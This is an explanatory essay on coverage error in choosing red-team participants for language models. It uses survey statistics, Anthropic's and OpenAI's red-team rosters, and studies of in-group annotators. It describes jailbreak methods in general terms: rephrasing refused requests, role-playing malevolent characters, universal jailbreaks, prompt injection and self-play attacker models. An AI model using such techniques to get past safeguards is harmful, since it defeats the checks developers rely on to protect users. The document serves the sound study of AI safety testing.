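# Coverage error in the choice of red-team participants for language models

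## What coverage error is, and how it applies to red teaming

Red teaming is an attempt to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted output, in order to find its failures before the public does. Testers red-team a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly by talking to it. A tester asks for something the model should refuse, such as a joke mocking a religious minority or instructions for making a poison. If the model refuses, the tester rephrases the request, puts it in a story, switches language or works up to it over several turns. A person or another model then judges whether the replies were harmful, and the developer uses the results to retrain the model, add filters or decide whether to release it.

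Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red teaming" to the US military, which in the 1960s used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the idea of studying a system as an adversary would. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, described AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Feffer and colleagues point out that this definition leaves much open, including who besides the developers should take part.

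A review of six exercises found three kinds of team: hand-picked subject experts, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and language models that attack other models (automated red teaming). The choice of team affected the findings. Crowds with limited time chose topics where harmful output was easy to produce, and may have left harder ones untested. Experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the practice has shrunk from an exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in single models. Like the review, it calls for teams that combine several specialisms.

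### Target population, frame and roster

Survey statisticians have terms for describing whom their methods fail to reach. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a working paper for US government statisticians, defines the target population as everyone about whom the survey's sponsor wants information. The sampling frame is the list or channel from which the survey can draw people, such as a register of addresses. Undercoverage occurs when the frame omits part of the target population. For example, a telephone survey of US residents cannot select people who have no telephone.

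A red team's target population is everyone the exercise is meant to support conclusions about. The frame might be a company's professional network, or the members of a crowdwork platform, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The roster is the people who take part. If a company finds fifty testers through its contacts at American and British universities, those contacts are its frame, even if nobody has written them down. A trader in Kano who uses the model in Hausa is not among them, so the company cannot select her, however carefully it chooses from its contacts.

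Undercoverage is hard to notice from the collected data alone. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that coverage error "leaves no trace of its existence", so statisticians can measure it only against an outside source. For example, the records of an English-language red-teaming exercise contain no evidence of how conversations in Hausa would have gone.

Deliberately excluding a group is not coverage error if the stated target population excludes it too. For example, the Current Population Survey, which the United States uses to calculate its unemployment rate, leaves people in institutions out of both its target population and its frame. The same omission would bias an estimate of how many adults have a disability. Similarly, a developer may test a model only in English and report a result for English-speaking users, but coverage error arises if someone applies that result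 to all users.

Red teamers use "coverage" in their own sense. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, uses it to mean a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface", the full range of harms the model might cause. A team can test every category on its list of harms without including anyone who speaks Hausa.

### Three populations behind one roster

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's working paper *Survey Coverage* (1990) advises survey designers to ask first which population their problem refers to. For a language model, there are at least three such populations, and a single red-team roster may have to cover them all.

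The target population is the model's users when the question is about ordinary operation. How often the model gives unsafe replies, for example, depends on who uses it, in which languages and for what.

A model's output can affect people who don't use the model. For example, a model can help someone write a convincing slander about a person who has never used a chatbot. It can also repeat a stereotype that outsiders miss but its targets recognise immediately. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports a concern among researchers that red teams without diversity may miss some harms.

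Attackers, or threat actors, are people and organisations that might use the model to do harm. Their relevant characteristics are skill, resources and aims. The average attacker matters little if one capable group could do most of the damage. Feffer and colleagues would ask any red team, among other things, whether its resources realistically mirror those of the adversary.

These populations overlap, but a good sample of one can be a very poor sample of another. For example, a roster that matched a chatbot's users exactly by age, sex and country would contain hardly anyone able to culture a virus, and testing by a roster of virologists would reveal little about how the chatbot replies to teenagers who write in Hausa.

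### Coverage error among the other errors

Survey methodologists use the total survey error framework to set out all the ways a survey figure can depart from the truth. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, find that its lasting value is in survey design, where several kinds of error have to be balanced against cost. The framework has two branches, measurement and representation. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the framework to data from online platforms, divides representation errors into coverage, sampling, nonresponse and adjustment errors. Adjustment errors come from attempts to correct the other three.

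Sampling error is the chance variation that arises because only some members of the frame take part. Two random groups of fifty from the same crowdwork platform would find somewhat different things. This error shrinks as the roster grows.

Nonresponse error arises when people on the frame are invited but do not take part. The organiser knows whom they invited and can often compare those who came with those who did not. The committee's 1990 paper counts nonresponse as a form of coverage error, while its 2001 paper keeps them apart. Separating them is useful for red teaming because they have different remedies. Higher pay or a more convenient schedule may persuade someone who declined, but will not help recruit someone who never heard of the exercise. An open call for volunteers makes the two errors harder to tell apart because the organiser has no list of invitations to check.

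Measurement error is a mistake about what happened once somebody did take part. In red teaming much of it comes from judging. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, study the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output sought. If a is the true rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × a + (share of failures the judge mistakes for successes) × (1 − a).

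In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that, on 141 safety test items, differences among three AI judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores and the wording of the prompts for less than 0.5%. A developer with that problem should spend money on judging, but better judging won't fill the gap if the red-team roster produces no conversations in Hausa.

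### The size of the bias

The effect of undercoverage on an average follows from a line of algebra. Let W be the share of the target population that the frame misses, C the average among the people it covers, and U the average among those it does not. The true average is a weighted sum of the two:

true average = (1 − W) × C + W × U

A survey of the frame, however well run, estimates C. Subtracting the true average from C gives

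coverage bias = W × (C − U)

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives an example in which a survey covers 90% of a population, and 5% of the people covered smoke, are unemployed, or have some other characteristic. If the rate among the 10% not covered is 15%, the true rate is 6%. The bias is 0.1 × (5 − 15), or minus one percentage point.

Suppose English makes up 50% of a language model's use, and 2% of its replies in English are unsafe. Other widely used languages make up 35%, with 4% unsafe. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training models, make up the remaining 15%, with 12% unsafe. The true overall rate of unsafe replies is 0.50 × 2% + 0.35 × 4% + 0.15 × 12% = 4.2%. The table shows the rate that different rosters of testers would find if their testing matched actual use in the languages they cover.

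| Languages on the roster | Share of use covered | Unsafe rate found | Coverage bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 2.0% | −2.2 points |
| English and other widely used languages | 85% | 2.8% | −1.4 points |
| All | 100% | 4.2% | 0 |

For the middle row, C is 2.82% and U is 12%, so the bias is 0.15 × (2.82 − 12), or about −1.4 points. This bias does not depend on the number of testers. More testing from the same frame can even mislead a reader who trusts the margin of error more than less testing would. With 400 independently sampled replies, the usual 95% confidence interval around 2.8% would run from about 1.2% to 4.4%, which includes the true rate. With 40,000 replies, it would run from 2.7% to 3.0% and miss the true rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats a large enough sample and a sample that represents deployment as separate requirements.

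Weighting can correct the estimate when a roster has the right groups in the wrong proportions. Suppose testers spent a third of their effort on each of the three language groups. The raw rate would be 6.0%, and weighting each group by its share of use would bring it back to 4.2%. Statisticians call this poststratification, and it works to the extent that the people missing from each group resemble the people present. It can't correct for a group with no testers, because there is no rate for that group to weight.

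Even a very large sample can have coverage error, as a national census shows. A census tries to count everybody, so it has no sampling error to reduce, but it can still miss people. Uruguay's 2023 census put the country's population at about 3.4 million, and a follow-up survey estimated that the fieldwork had missed 10.3% of it. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) reports that in Montevideo the count missed about 18% of people in the poorest stratum (a subgroup that statisticians treat separately) and roughly 3% in the richest. The people it reached were older and better off than the country as a whole. The statistics institute tried filling in absent households with the records of similar households that it had counted, but this hardly changed the estimates because those records also came from the covered population. Ferreira and Goyeneche instead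 reweighted the counted households, using outside information about who was missing. A red team cannot reweight its participants this way if it knows neither its target population nor the shares of the groups within it.

### Red teaming as a search

Many red teamers would object that their job is to find failures, not to estimate an average as a survey does. A recipe for a nerve agent is just as alarming if the tester who extracted it was unrepresentative. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for some red teaming, which serves as an "existence proof" that brings to light problems nobody had thought of and does not attempt to count them.

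The objection is sound as far as the bias formula goes. But a search also depends on who does the searching. Suppose a model has a particular failure, and let p be the chance that a given tester finds it in the time available. That tester misses it with chance 1 − p. If the testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of these terms, so the chance that at least one finds it is

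1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a failure appears only in idiomatic use of one language, an outsider might have a 0.1% chance of finding it, perhaps through a translation tool, while a speaker of the language might have a 5% chance. At those rates, a group of 100 outsiders has a 9.5% chance of finding the failure, and a group of 30 speakers has a 79% chance. It would take about 1,540 outsiders to match the 30 speakers. Replacing just 10 of the 100 outsiders with speakers raises the group's chance from 9.5% to 45%. If outsiders have no chance of finding the failure, adding more of them doesn't help.

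Assuming that testers work independently overstates the coverage of a group of similar testers, because people with the same training tend to try the same tricks. If a hundred testers all make the same attempt, they find little more than one tester would.

Evidence that searchers differ comes from older kinds of testing. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws in software. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a programme, but the total found rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers enrolled. They take this as support for a theory that each researcher has a distinct mix of skills and habits and so finds flaws that others would miss. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern could be that programmes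 with more flaws attract more people.

A usability test of a search engine for Dutch archaeologists bears more directly on whether different groups find different problems. The testers came from commerce, universities and government, and *Usability Evaluation for Online Professional Search in the Dutch Archaeology Domain* (2021) reports that 18 of the 31 distinct problems came from only one of these categories. New problems had almost stopped appearing after the fifth tester, but the ninth, the only commercial excavator, raised two more. With so few testers, some of the 18 must be due to chance, since any problem that only one person mentions is automatically counted as coming from one category.

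Usability researchers have also studied how many testers are enough. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a model of discovery to 11 studies. Nielsen (2000) later recommended testing three or four people from each group when there are two distinct groups of users, and three from each when there are more. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* objects that the underlying formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how much individuals differ in what they discover. The advice to recruit from every distinct group applies to red teaming, but the numbers do not, because usability problems tend to be easy to run into. If each speaker had a 5% chance of finding the imagined failure, three speakers would find it only 14% of the time.

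Which formula applies depends on the claim. A developer who announces that 2.8% of replies are unsafe, or that the new model is half as vulnerable as the old one, is making a claim about an average, so the bias formula applies. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that such a rate is an estimate of a population quantity, and that it means little until the developer has specified what counts as success, what goals the attackers have and what conditions they work under. If the exercise produces a list of failures for engineers to fix, the search formula applies. It usually applies to questions about attackers too, because an attacker may need only one success.

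The two formulas can give very different results for a small group, because the group's share of the population limits how much its absence can bias an average, but not how much its absence can reduce the chance of finding a failure. Suppose low-resource languages made up 1% of the imagined model's use instead of 15%. Leaving them out would lower the measured unsafe rate by less than a tenth of a point, which hardly anyone would notice. But the chance of finding the failure specific to one of those languages would still be 9.5% with a hundred outsiders and 79% with thirty speakers.

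A statement that testers looked hard and found nothing serious has features of both, since it uses an unsuccessful search to support a conclusion about the model. Kaur gives a way to price it. A clean result from n independent trials multiplies the odds that the model is risky by

((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))ⁿ

where q₁ is the chance that one trial produces harm if the model is risky, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. Apply this to the failure above, with each tester as a trial and q₀ set at zero because nobody can find a failure that does not exist. Someone who began by thinking it an even bet that the failure existed should, after a clean report from the hundred outsiders, still put the probability at about 47%. After a clean report from the thirty speakers it should fall to about 18%. A failure that somebody does find, and can reproduce, needs no such discount for the make-up of the roster.

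Excluding people does no harm if they would have found the same things as the people included. In the bias formula, C then equals U, so the difference is zero. In the search formula, every p is the same, so only the number of testers matters. For example, a model that reveals private data to anyone who pastes in a certain string of characters will do so for a tester from any country. An argument for widening a roster therefore needs evidence, for each missing group, that its members would try or notice different things.

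Sometimes the evidence shows that leaving people out causes little bias. In the early 1990s a US education survey reached people only by telephone, which left out about 6% of the population. Statisticians used another survey to compare households with and without telephones, and found that the bias was not very large for adults and fairly small for children under three. They advised more caution with poorly covered groups such as Black children.

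## Who was on the red teams that OpenAI and Anthropic have described

Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models for a study published in 2022 (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Of these, 307 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, and 17 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic suggested some topics but let participants choose how to make the model misbehave.

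Anthropic also asked the workers to fill in a short demographic survey, and 115 of them did.

| Characteristic | Answers from 115 red-team members |
|---|---|
| Gender | Female 60 (52.2%), male 54 (47.0%), non-binary 1 (0.9%) |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual 94 (81.7%), bisexual 14 (12.2%), gay or lesbian 5 (4.3%), unsure 1, other 1 |
| Age | None aged 18–24, 29 aged 25–34 (25.2%), 39 aged 35–44 (33.9%), 27 aged 45–54 (23.5%), 16 aged 55–64 (13.9%), 2 aged 65 or over (1.7%), 2 not stated |
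| Ethnicity | White 94 (81.7%), Black 10 (8.7%), Asian 3 (2.6%), American Indian or Alaska Native 2 (1.7%), Hispanic 1, Middle Eastern or North African 1, Pacific Islander 1, other 2, not stated 1 |
| Education | College degree 62 (53.9%), high school or some college 40 (34.8%), graduate or professional degree 12 (10.4%), other 1 |
| Disability | None 106 (92%), difficulty moving around 4, difficulty with vision, cognition or self-care 1 each, other 2 |

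About two-thirds of the respondents had at least a college degree, against 33% in the US census figures that Anthropic used for comparison. About 80% were white, against 76% in the census, but the racial gap is probably wider than those figures suggest. The census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, so its 76% includes many Hispanic people who also call themselves white. Anthropic's respondents each chose one answer from a single list, so some of the 94 who chose white may also be Hispanic. Even so, one Hispanic respondent in 115 is very few for a country where Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the population. Another 209 workers did not answer the survey, so the results may not accurately describe the whole group.

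About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of some 620 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. One way to measure this concentration is to square each worker's share of the attacks, add up the squares and divide one by the total. The result would be 324 if everyone had contributed equally, but with Anthropic's figures it is about 77 at most. Anthropic collected the survey answers anonymously, so it could not tell whether the prolific workers resembled the people in the table, or whether workers of different ages or backgrounds attacked the models differently.

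Anthropic's sampling frame was US residents registered on two websites for finding work, so it excluded people abroad and people who do not look for work online. It could include specialists only by chance, and Anthropic did not know which workers were specialists. Some workers asked the model for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that those workers knew enough to judge the replies.

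The crowd also missed some kinds of attack in its nearly 39,000 attempts. Nobody in it tried to get malicious code out of the models, although they had learned partly from computer code. A few of Anthropic's own staff, who were outside the frame from which the crowd was drawn, found in informal tests that they could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character. They report that this type of attack was missing from the crowd's data.

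### Experts, and the languages they spoke

The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in 2023, describes more than 50 red-teamers whom OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022. OpenAI chose people whose earlier research or experience suggested expertise in fields such as fairness, chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. The company acknowledged that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

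OpenAI added that its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This bias may matter more than the testers' nationalities. A company that finds testers through their work on known risks will be good at testing for those risks, but its sampling frame will leave out people who have met a problem in ordinary life and never written about it. OpenAI says in a footnote to the card that it counts "lived experiences" as expertise, but a company that looks through research and industry contacts will have trouble finding people who have only that kind of expertise.

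Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, an article for the Financial Times, named 14 of the testers. Ten were based in the United States, two in Spain, one in Britain and one in Kenya. Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate of work, fifty people would have spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total.

Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only tester from Africa. He got prejudiced answers to questions about particular groups, and told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested in both English and Farsi and found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Testers who spoke only English could not have made that comparison. But with only one African tester, nobody can separate what Gollo noticed as an African user from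 what he noticed as a lawyer, or tell what a tester in Lagos or Cairo would have added.

The red team for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, was larger and more varied. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had "geographic backgrounds" in 29 countries. They worked in four phases between March and June 2024, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. These add up to 170, so many testers must have taken part in more than one phase.

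The testers spoke 45 languages between them, but they did not necessarily test the model in all of them. A tester who speaks Yoruba may do the whole exercise in English. OpenAI's account of the exercise lists "multilingual observations" as one of about a dozen topics, alongside copyright, impersonation and natural science, and does not give the number of conversations in any language. For a safeguard that detects the model speaking in an unapproved voice, OpenAI reports performance for only two categories, English and non-English. It also checked whether the model treated speakers differently, using 27 human voices from a wide range of countries, all speaking English.

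A team of 100 people can cover 45 languages only thinly. Suppose each tester spoke English and one other language, and the other 44 languages were evenly spread. Each would have two or three speakers. If each speaker has a 5% chance of finding a failure specific to the language, as in the earlier example, two speakers have about a 10% chance of finding it and three have about a 14% chance. It takes 14 speakers to reach a 50% chance, or more than 600 people for 44 languages. Fewer people would be needed if some testers spoke several languages and had time to test in each one.

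"Geographic background" is also ambiguous, since it could mean where someone lives or where they grew up before moving to London or San Francisco. OpenAI also lists the expertise that testers reported, which ranges from steganography (hiding messages) to child safety. The testers were still specialists, so the group was unlikely to include ordinary users without a specialty, whatever country they came from.

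### Why OpenAI starts from threats

OpenAI does not try to make its rosters resemble a population, because it recruits people according to the risks it wants to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that begins with threat modelling, a structured attempt to work out what could go wrong. Staff look at early test results, past policy breaches and the ways they expect people to use the system. Ideally they then write a question or hypothesis for each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers determine whom they recruit. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and the possibility of the model acting autonomously, which called for scientists and security specialists. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, bias and misinformation mattered more.

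Ahmad and colleagues mention education, gender, age, location and language as characteristics a company might vary among its red teamers, but say that the right mix depends on the system. Their aims for outside red teaming are to discover new risks, test safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge and get an independent view. None of these requires estimating how often something happens, which is the usual reason for wanting a representative sample. Such a sample might even be a hindrance, since it would contain very few specialists. Some of the drawbacks they list are also reasons to prefer small, trusted rosters. Red teaming is expensive, it can spread knowledge of dangerous techniques, and the material can distress testers, particularly those from marginalised groups.

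The weakness in this reasoning is that OpenAI's own staff usually make the first choice of threats, because they know the model best. If none of them suspects a failure, the company has no reason to recruit the people most likely to find it. Ahmad and colleagues reply that outside testers then broaden the list, and sometimes they do. For example, GPT-4o's testers found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering, but anyone talking to the model might run into that failure. Testers chosen for one set of worries are much less likely to find a failure that only appears to people unlike them.

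The paper also mentions public challenges and bounties, in which anyone eligible can compete for a prize. These reach people the company doesn't know, but only those who hear about the contest and want to enter.

For estimating average failure rates, OpenAI now has a better sampling frame than any red-team roster. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a "deployment simulation", in which OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and labels the results with software. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Such a sample includes each language roughly in proportion to its use, and OpenAI doesn't need to recruit anyone. It leaves out users who do not let OpenAI use their data, conversations that include images or other media, and everyone who does not use ChatGPT. A failure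 confined to a rarely used language would hardly change the overall rate, and labelling software that handles the language poorly might miss it entirely.

### Organisations in place of individuals

The same card, published in July 2026, gives less detail about the people who tested the safeguards than the GPT-4o card gave about its testers. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, worked on the model for more than a month. They used both human experts and automated methods, and concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. The account of this work does not give the number of testers or any languages or countries.

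OpenAI prefers organisations it has worked with before because they already understand its policies and safeguards. It also gave them information that a real attacker would lack, including the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. Both practices probably make each tester more effective, but they may also make the testers more alike, since the same people return to each model with techniques they developed on the last one. The sampling frame is now the staff and contacts of four contractors, so a skilled tester outside that group cannot be chosen.

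Later documents also identify testers mostly by organisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools, and AI models used as attackers in its description of tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The biosecurity group SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, for 18 days before delivering its final report, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Readers can infer roughly what skills were available from an organisation's name, but not how many people used them or in which languages.

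Outside testers may not be free to supply details that the companies leave out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, regardless of the result. Under a sample contract, the contract's terms are also confidential. OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red teaming, so red teamers may work under different terms. But the sampling frame for the assessments excludes any researcher who will not accept a company's right to approve publication.

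### Attackers that are not people

When a company can recruit only so many people, one remedy is to have AI models write the attacks. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With nothing blocking its replies, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. It solved 10.0% with OpenAI's early safeguards switched on, and none after further work.

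OpenAI has also trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. It learns by self-play, which means it improves by competing against versions of itself or other models, and it is especially good at prompt injection. OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. In a separate set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that wasn't used in Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra had learned to resist more than one attacker.

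Automated attackers avoid several limits of a human red team. Developers do not have to advertise for them, contract them or schedule them, and horrible replies do not distress them. They can also write in far more languages than most people, so a developer with no contacts in northern Nigeria could, in principle, generate 10,000 conversations in Hausa.

But people still have to choose what an automated search looks for. OpenAI aimed its very large search at one kind of failure, the universal jailbreak, and scored it on one kind of task, so it reveals little about how the model answers a teenager who writes in Hausa about self-harm. The search also missed some universal jailbreaks that a different team found. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected that more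 testing would find others like them. The comparison is not entirely fair to the automated search, because the institute had inside information about the safeguards and OpenAI does not say how the institute's rounds overlapped with the search.

Automation can also reproduce the gaps in a human red team. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI took prompts from DALL-E 3's human testers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and turned the results into a reusable test. If none of the testers had thought of a particular kind of harmful image, GPT-4 would have had no seed prompt for it. GPT-Red can invent its own strategies, so it depends less on human examples, but people still decide what counts as a successful attack.

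### The effect of instructions

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much those human decisions affect what an automated attacker achieves. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways. Some instructions contained a long definition of a single risk. Others, including Anthropic's in 2022, contained little more than a request that the tester make the AI behave badly.

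They then took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and had a model rewrite each for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy, with three levels of detail for each type of harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest asked for help making a particular poison. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them on five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

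More detailed instructions sometimes raised the success rate and sometimes lowered it. For autonomy, the rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the narrowest. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The largest difference in the pooled results was between instructions that included examples of attacks, which succeeded 21.7% of the time, and those that did not, which succeeded 14.4% of the time. Instructions that defined the harm did slightly worse than those that did not, perhaps because a formal definition makes a dangerous request easier to recognise.

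Feffer and colleagues compared the influence of these choices by fitting a statistical model to the results. A typical change in the type of harm the attacker was told to look for altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model, which altered them by a factor of 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed to begin with, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions did not ask for, and that developers should publish the instructions along with the results.

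That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports some parts of it better than others. The difference between types of harm may not come from framing, since developers may guard against some harms more carefully. The researchers did not assign examples and definitions at random, because these came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. A success rate also doesn't show how many distinct failures were found. Two sets of instructions could succeed equally often and find entirely different problems, or the same problem repeatedly.

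The experiment involved no human testers, so it does not show whether people would respond to the instructions in the same way, or whether hiring different people would have changed the results more. Its main runs also used a single attacking model, so they do not show whether attackers given different personas, such as a teenager or a retired engineer, would search more widely. Instructions for automated attackers often assign a role, but typically a generic one such as "expert red-teaming assistant". Ten thousand runs with that role may be more like repeated attempts by one person than attempts by 10,000 different people.

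## Whether members of a targeted group find or see more

A red team might recruit members of the groups that a model insults or stereotypes because they may think of attacks that outsiders would not try, and may recognise harm in replies that outsiders would miss. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind, tested both ideas. Annotators from the targeted group judged more often than other annotators that the model had misbehaved, but attackers from the targeted group were not significantly better than other attackers at making it misbehave.

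In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, and 286 people judged the results. There were 313 participants in total, so at least 198 did both. Software assembled the instructions for each conversation from up to five parameters. The instructions specified a rule to break, how hard to push and a use to imitate (such as looking for information), and testers were asked to choose a topic. For rules on hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, by race, gender or both. Half the attacks on a target group were made by its own members and the rest by outsiders.

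Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers normally chose annotators from the targeted group, a practice they call demographic matching. For comparison, they also sent some conversations to annotators outside the group.

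### Judging the replies

In-group annotators said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives three figures for out-group annotators: 30% in the text, 39% in the main table and 38% in an appendix. The two higher figures are more believable because the main table puts the out-group rate at 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so a combined rate of 30% is impossible and even 39% looks slightly low. The reported p-value of 0.01 (the chance of a gap at least this large if the two groups judged alike) also fits a gap of 6 points far better than one of 15.

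An early version of the preprint also gave conflicting participant counts, with 227 attackers and 308 annotators in one place and 286 attackers and 225 annotators in another. In the revision of 23 October 2024, the counts were consistently 225 attackers and 286 annotators, but the out-group rates still conflicted. Weidinger and colleagues presented the paper the following month at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

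Most of the gap came from hate speech, where in-group annotators found a violation in 50% of cases and out-group annotators in 41%. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two groups also seemed to apply different standards. In-group annotators more often objected when the chatbot alluded to a group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Out-group annotators more often objected when a user said something offensive and the chatbot failed to challenge it. They also more readily excused replies that contained a disclaimer. A team with only one kind of annotator would therefore miss some of what the other kind objects to, not just report fewer problems overall.

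The experiment had no outside standard of harm, so it cannot show which group was right. In-group annotators may recognise real violations that others miss, or they may count some acceptable replies as violations. Weidinger and colleagues argue for giving them priority partly on grounds of legitimacy, since the people whom hate speech targets have a stronger claim to say what offends them. This is a reasonable argument for their authority, but it does not show that their ratings are more accurate. Only 17% of the conversations had annotators from both groups, which weakens the comparison because the groups were mostly rating different material.

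In-group annotators sometimes see less harm than outsiders do. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with three in-group and three out-group annotators for each post. In-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In most disagreements, outsiders called a post toxic that members of the group considered harmless, especially if it was about women, Jews or LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. For posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

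Part of that 27.5% must be ordinary disagreement between individuals. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two panels of three people from the same group would also have disagreed about many posts. But chance does not explain why the direction of the difference varied between groups. A developer cannot correct for missing in-group annotators by adding a few points to every harm rate, because for some groups the correction would be in the wrong direction.

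Automated toxicity ratings also often differ from those of the targeted group. Suvarna and colleagues found that existing tools for detecting toxic language matched the in-group judgment on 63.6% of posts on average. A developer who replaces human annotators with such a tool may therefore reproduce an outsider's view of harm at a much larger scale.

Ratings also depend on whether people are asked about harm to themselves or to others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports how harmful people found AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. For harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average of 1.20 and white raters 0.77. When asked how harmful other people would find the same images, they gave 1.35 and 1.15, which narrowed the gap from 0.43 to 0.20. White raters apparently knew that others would object more than they did. Their estimate of 1.15 was close to Black raters' 1.20 for harm to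 themselves and higher than any other ethnic group's rating on that question. Women also rated harm to themselves higher than men did, at 1.08 against 0.85. The three generations of raters averaged 0.96 or 0.97, so leaving one out would have barely changed the overall average for this task. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of similar ratings, suggests that women and non-white annotators may have been more sensitive to some categories of image because those categories more often depicted them.

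### Making the attacks

In STAR, in-group attackers got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for out-group attackers. In-group attackers got it to break the particular rule they had been told to target in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for out-group attackers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.30, respectively).

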